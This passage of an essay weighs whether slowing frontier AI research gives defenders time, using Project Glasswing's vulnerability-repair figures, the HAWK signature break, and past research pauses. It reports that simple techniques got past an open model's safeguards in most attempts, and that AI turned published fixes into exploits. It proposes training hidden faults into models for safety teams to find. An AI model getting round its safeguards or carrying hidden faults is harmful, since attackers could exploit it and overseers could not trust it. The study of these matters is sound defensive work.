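The lag also shrinks automatically when the leaders slow down. Suppose open models are seven months behind, the leaders drop to half speed, and the open developers keep their old pace. The open developers will catch up in 14 months even if they learn nothing extra from the slowdown. A better test is to compare when open models reach a fixed level of ability with a forecast of when they would. If they reach it later than forecast, the slowdown has held followers back too, as the AI Futures Project expects.

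### Seven months of warning and ten months of repair

Suppose a frontier model gains a dangerous hacking ability in month 0, an open model matches it in month 7, and repairing the flaws that such a model can find takes ten months. If defenders get the frontier model immediately, they finish in month 10, so for three months attackers can download an equally capable model and use it on unrepaired software. Delaying the open model by three months would close that gap.

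The delay needed equals the month in which repair starts, plus the repair time, minus the lag.

| Repair starts | Repair ends | Delay to the open model needed |
|---|---|---|
| Month −3, using older models | Month 7 | None |
| Month 0, when the frontier model is ready | Month 10 | 3 months |
| Month 4, after a first serious attack | Month 14 | 7 months |
| Month 7, when the open model appears | Month 17 | 10 months |

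The ten-month delay in the last row is enough only if repair starts in month 7 whatever happens to the open model. If defenders wait until they can see the open model, the delay postpones the start of repair to month 17, and their software is still exposed for ten months. A longer delay wouldn't reduce that exposure, because it would postpone repair by the same amount.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on which model it delays. If the frontier model arrives three months late and the open model still follows seven months behind it, defenders gain nothing. If the open model keeps to its original date, defenders finish in month 13 and the exposed period doubles to six months. To help defenders, the delay has to come after they have the frontier model and before attackers have an equivalent. Open developers would need to take ten months to make seven months' worth of progress, which is 70%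 of their usual speed.

An American cap doesn't bind Chinese developers, so it could slow them only indirectly. If American companies halted in month 0 and that halved the speed of Chinese developers, the Chinese developers would take 14 months to catch up, four more than the repair needs. Nobody has measured how much a halt would slow them.

### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is the closest real case to starting repair in month 0. Anthropic launched the programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April with Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organisations had access at first. In June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more. Anthropic chose them itself and set up no comparison group.

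Organisations that repaired their own software seem to have used the time well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. But Anthropic and its partners supplied these figures, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German AI website, notes that outsiders can't see what partners quietly repair in their own products.

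The public record for open-source software is less encouraging. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so the long delays come mainly from flaws waiting in the queue. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported flaws of all kinds in 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to the reports of 3,635 of these flaws but had patched far fewer.

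How good or bad this looks depends on what counts as a known flaw and what counts as a repair.

| Repairs counted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 629 with a released fix | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 12.4% |
| 629 with a released fix | 37,966 possible flaws | 1.7% |
| 217 marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 37,966 possible flaws | 0.6% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the lowest figure and adds that the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and November. KIberblick explains that the 217 include only flaws with a particular status in the ledger, while the 629 include every flaw that maintainers have released a fix for. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. The 12.4% figure is the fairest of the three for judging maintainers, since they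 can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them. Even that may be too low, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside check and some probably describe flaws that aren't real.

False or exaggerated vulnerability reports use up the time that early access is meant to provide. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A fair measure of useful time would therefore rely on maintainers' ratings.

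The head start soon ended. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at exploiting flaws. Z.ai released them at the end of that month, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, close to the score of over 85% that Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives for the best language models.

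Safeguards on the open model, GLM-5.3, offered little extra protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic published the paper and has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous, though CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 highly capable. However, Barry estimates that the model matched closed models from the start of the year, before Mythos Preview, so defenders may have kept some advantage after August.

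If maintainers patched at a steady rate between Anthropic's counts in May and November, they had fixed only about 400 of the reported flaws when GLM-5.3 came out. At that rate, about three patches a day, another three months would have added roughly 300, a small part of the backlog. Businesses repairing their own code with one of Anthropic's public models patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. More people to review and apply fixes would therefore have helped open-source projects much more than a short delay.

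A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is before users install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Counting updated machines would measure protection better than counting patches, but it is harder.

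VulnCheck has found evidence of attackers using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could also mean that defenders fixed the most useful flaws first, and without a comparison group nobody can tell which explanation is right.

### HAWK and the withheld cryptographic findings

The withdrawal of HAWK shows how easy a flaw can be to fix when someone finds it early enough. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For a 128-bit key, that would reduce the work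 of breaking it from about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No equipment had to be replaced, because no one had deployed the scheme. The long wait between proposing a standard and adopting it had left time to find the flaw. But a new AI model found what human reviewers had missed, so if a slowdown had kept such a model from defenders, HAWK might have been adopted with the flaw. The case is better evidence for testing before deployment than for slowing AI research.

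More troubling findings became public in December. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government that their models had found cryptographic weaknesses, which the companies said posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

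Withholding a finding helps only if someone replaces the weak systems before anyone else discovers the same weakness. The companies have published no figures on either point. Many outsiders could afford the HAWK attack, and if open models reach today's frontier within a few months, some outsiders will have suitable tools. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

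We can learn little about a general slowdown from these cases, because the companies kept improving their models throughout. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview and who could read certain findings, but it didn't cut its research to gain time for defenders. Nobody set a growth forecast to measure a slowdown against, and no rival had agreed to any limit. All the cases also concern computer security, where people can count flaws and release fixes, while progress in making AI models trustworthy is much harder to measure.

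### When earlier pauses and warnings were used

Biologists made good use of the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research. That July, a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and Roy Curtiss's laboratory then bred such a strain. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in June 1976.

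The pause met the tests for a useful slowdown fairly well, because the riskiest experiments stopped, scientists produced specific protections, and rivals apparently didn't race ahead. But few laboratories could do the work then, many of them relied on public grants, and no company stood to earn billions by continuing. The dangers may also have been smaller than biologists feared. No disaster followed when officials relaxed the rules a few years later, so nobody can say how much harm the pause prevented.

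The move to quantum-resistant encryption shows that people can waste a long warning. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most online communication. The US standards agency NIST didn't open its competition for replacements until 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. A draft plan from that year would have allowed some use of the old methods until 2035, 41 years after Shor's result.

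The cryptographer Michele Mosca used arithmetic like that in the repair example. If data must stay secret for ten years and replacing the encryption takes another ten, the work has to begin at least 20 years before a quantum computer can break the old encryption, because attackers can record messages now and read them later. Few organisations treated this as urgent, since nobody knew when such a computer would exist and replacement was expensive.

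NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition used its time well once it began. In 2022, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on one processor core, after it had survived nearly five years of review. The slow parts were deciding to start and, later, replacing equipment in millions of places. A slowdown in AI would probably face similar problems unless governments set deadlines for using the time.

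### Jobs

Time might also help workers and governments adapt to automation, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much they have to adapt. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

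A government that wanted to give workers more time would need a different measure, such as the share of displaced workers who find similarly paid work within a year. It would also need to know whether a research cap helps workers at all, because employers can keep adopting existing models during a cap.

### A one-year trial

A trial could test these claims at modest cost if governments and companies agreed on its measures beforehand. One practical design would work as follows:

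1. The government requires every frontier company to hold its research compute at a fixed amount for a year. That amount would equal 20% of the company's compute on the first day, and auditors would check it.
2. Before the start, several forecasting groups publish what they expect METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index to show after six and twelve months, with and without the cap. Testers then measure the companies' best internal models.
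3. The forecasters also predict when open models will reach certain fixed levels on AISI's hacking tests.
4. Maintainers, paid for their time, agree on a list of serious flaws in several hundred open-source projects. A lottery gives half of the projects extra reviewers and compute immediately. The other half get the same help after six months.
5. One team at each company secretly trains faults into copies of a model, and a separate safety team tries to find them on a fixed budget. They repeat this with new faults every three months.
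6. The government lifts the cap in stages, and testers continue measuring for another year.

Choosing some companies by lottery to remain uncapped would give a cleaner comparison, but those companies would gain a commercial advantage and could cancel the time gained by capping the others. The lottery among software projects avoids both problems. With 340 projects in each half, an increase in the share of flaws repaired from 12% to 25% would be easy to detect even if each project counted as a single observation.

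The organisers would estimate the value of the delay by counting the repairs users installed between the date open models were due to reach a dangerous level and the date they actually reached it. Earlier repairs would have been in time even without the delay. The detection tests would give a similar but rougher measure for safety research. Neither measure would show how useful a slowdown would be late in a takeoff, when AI did most of the research.

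Several results would count against slowing:

- Internal models improve as fast as the forecasts without a cap. Either companies evade the limit or research depends less on compute than supporters think, and the audit should help to show which.
- Open models reach the fixed levels on the dates forecast without a cap. The leading companies have then given up part of their lead without protecting anyone.
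- Maintainers complete few extra repairs in the time gained, or only the projects with extra help make progress. Governments should then pay for more maintainers before they pay for more delay.
- Safety teams find no more of the hidden faults at the end of the year than at the beginning.
- A newer model, tested after the cap ends, quickly finds serious flaws that attackers had been using during the trial and that defenders' older models had missed.
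- Capabilities return to the old trend within a few months of the cap ending, and protective work has not advanced enough to cope with them.
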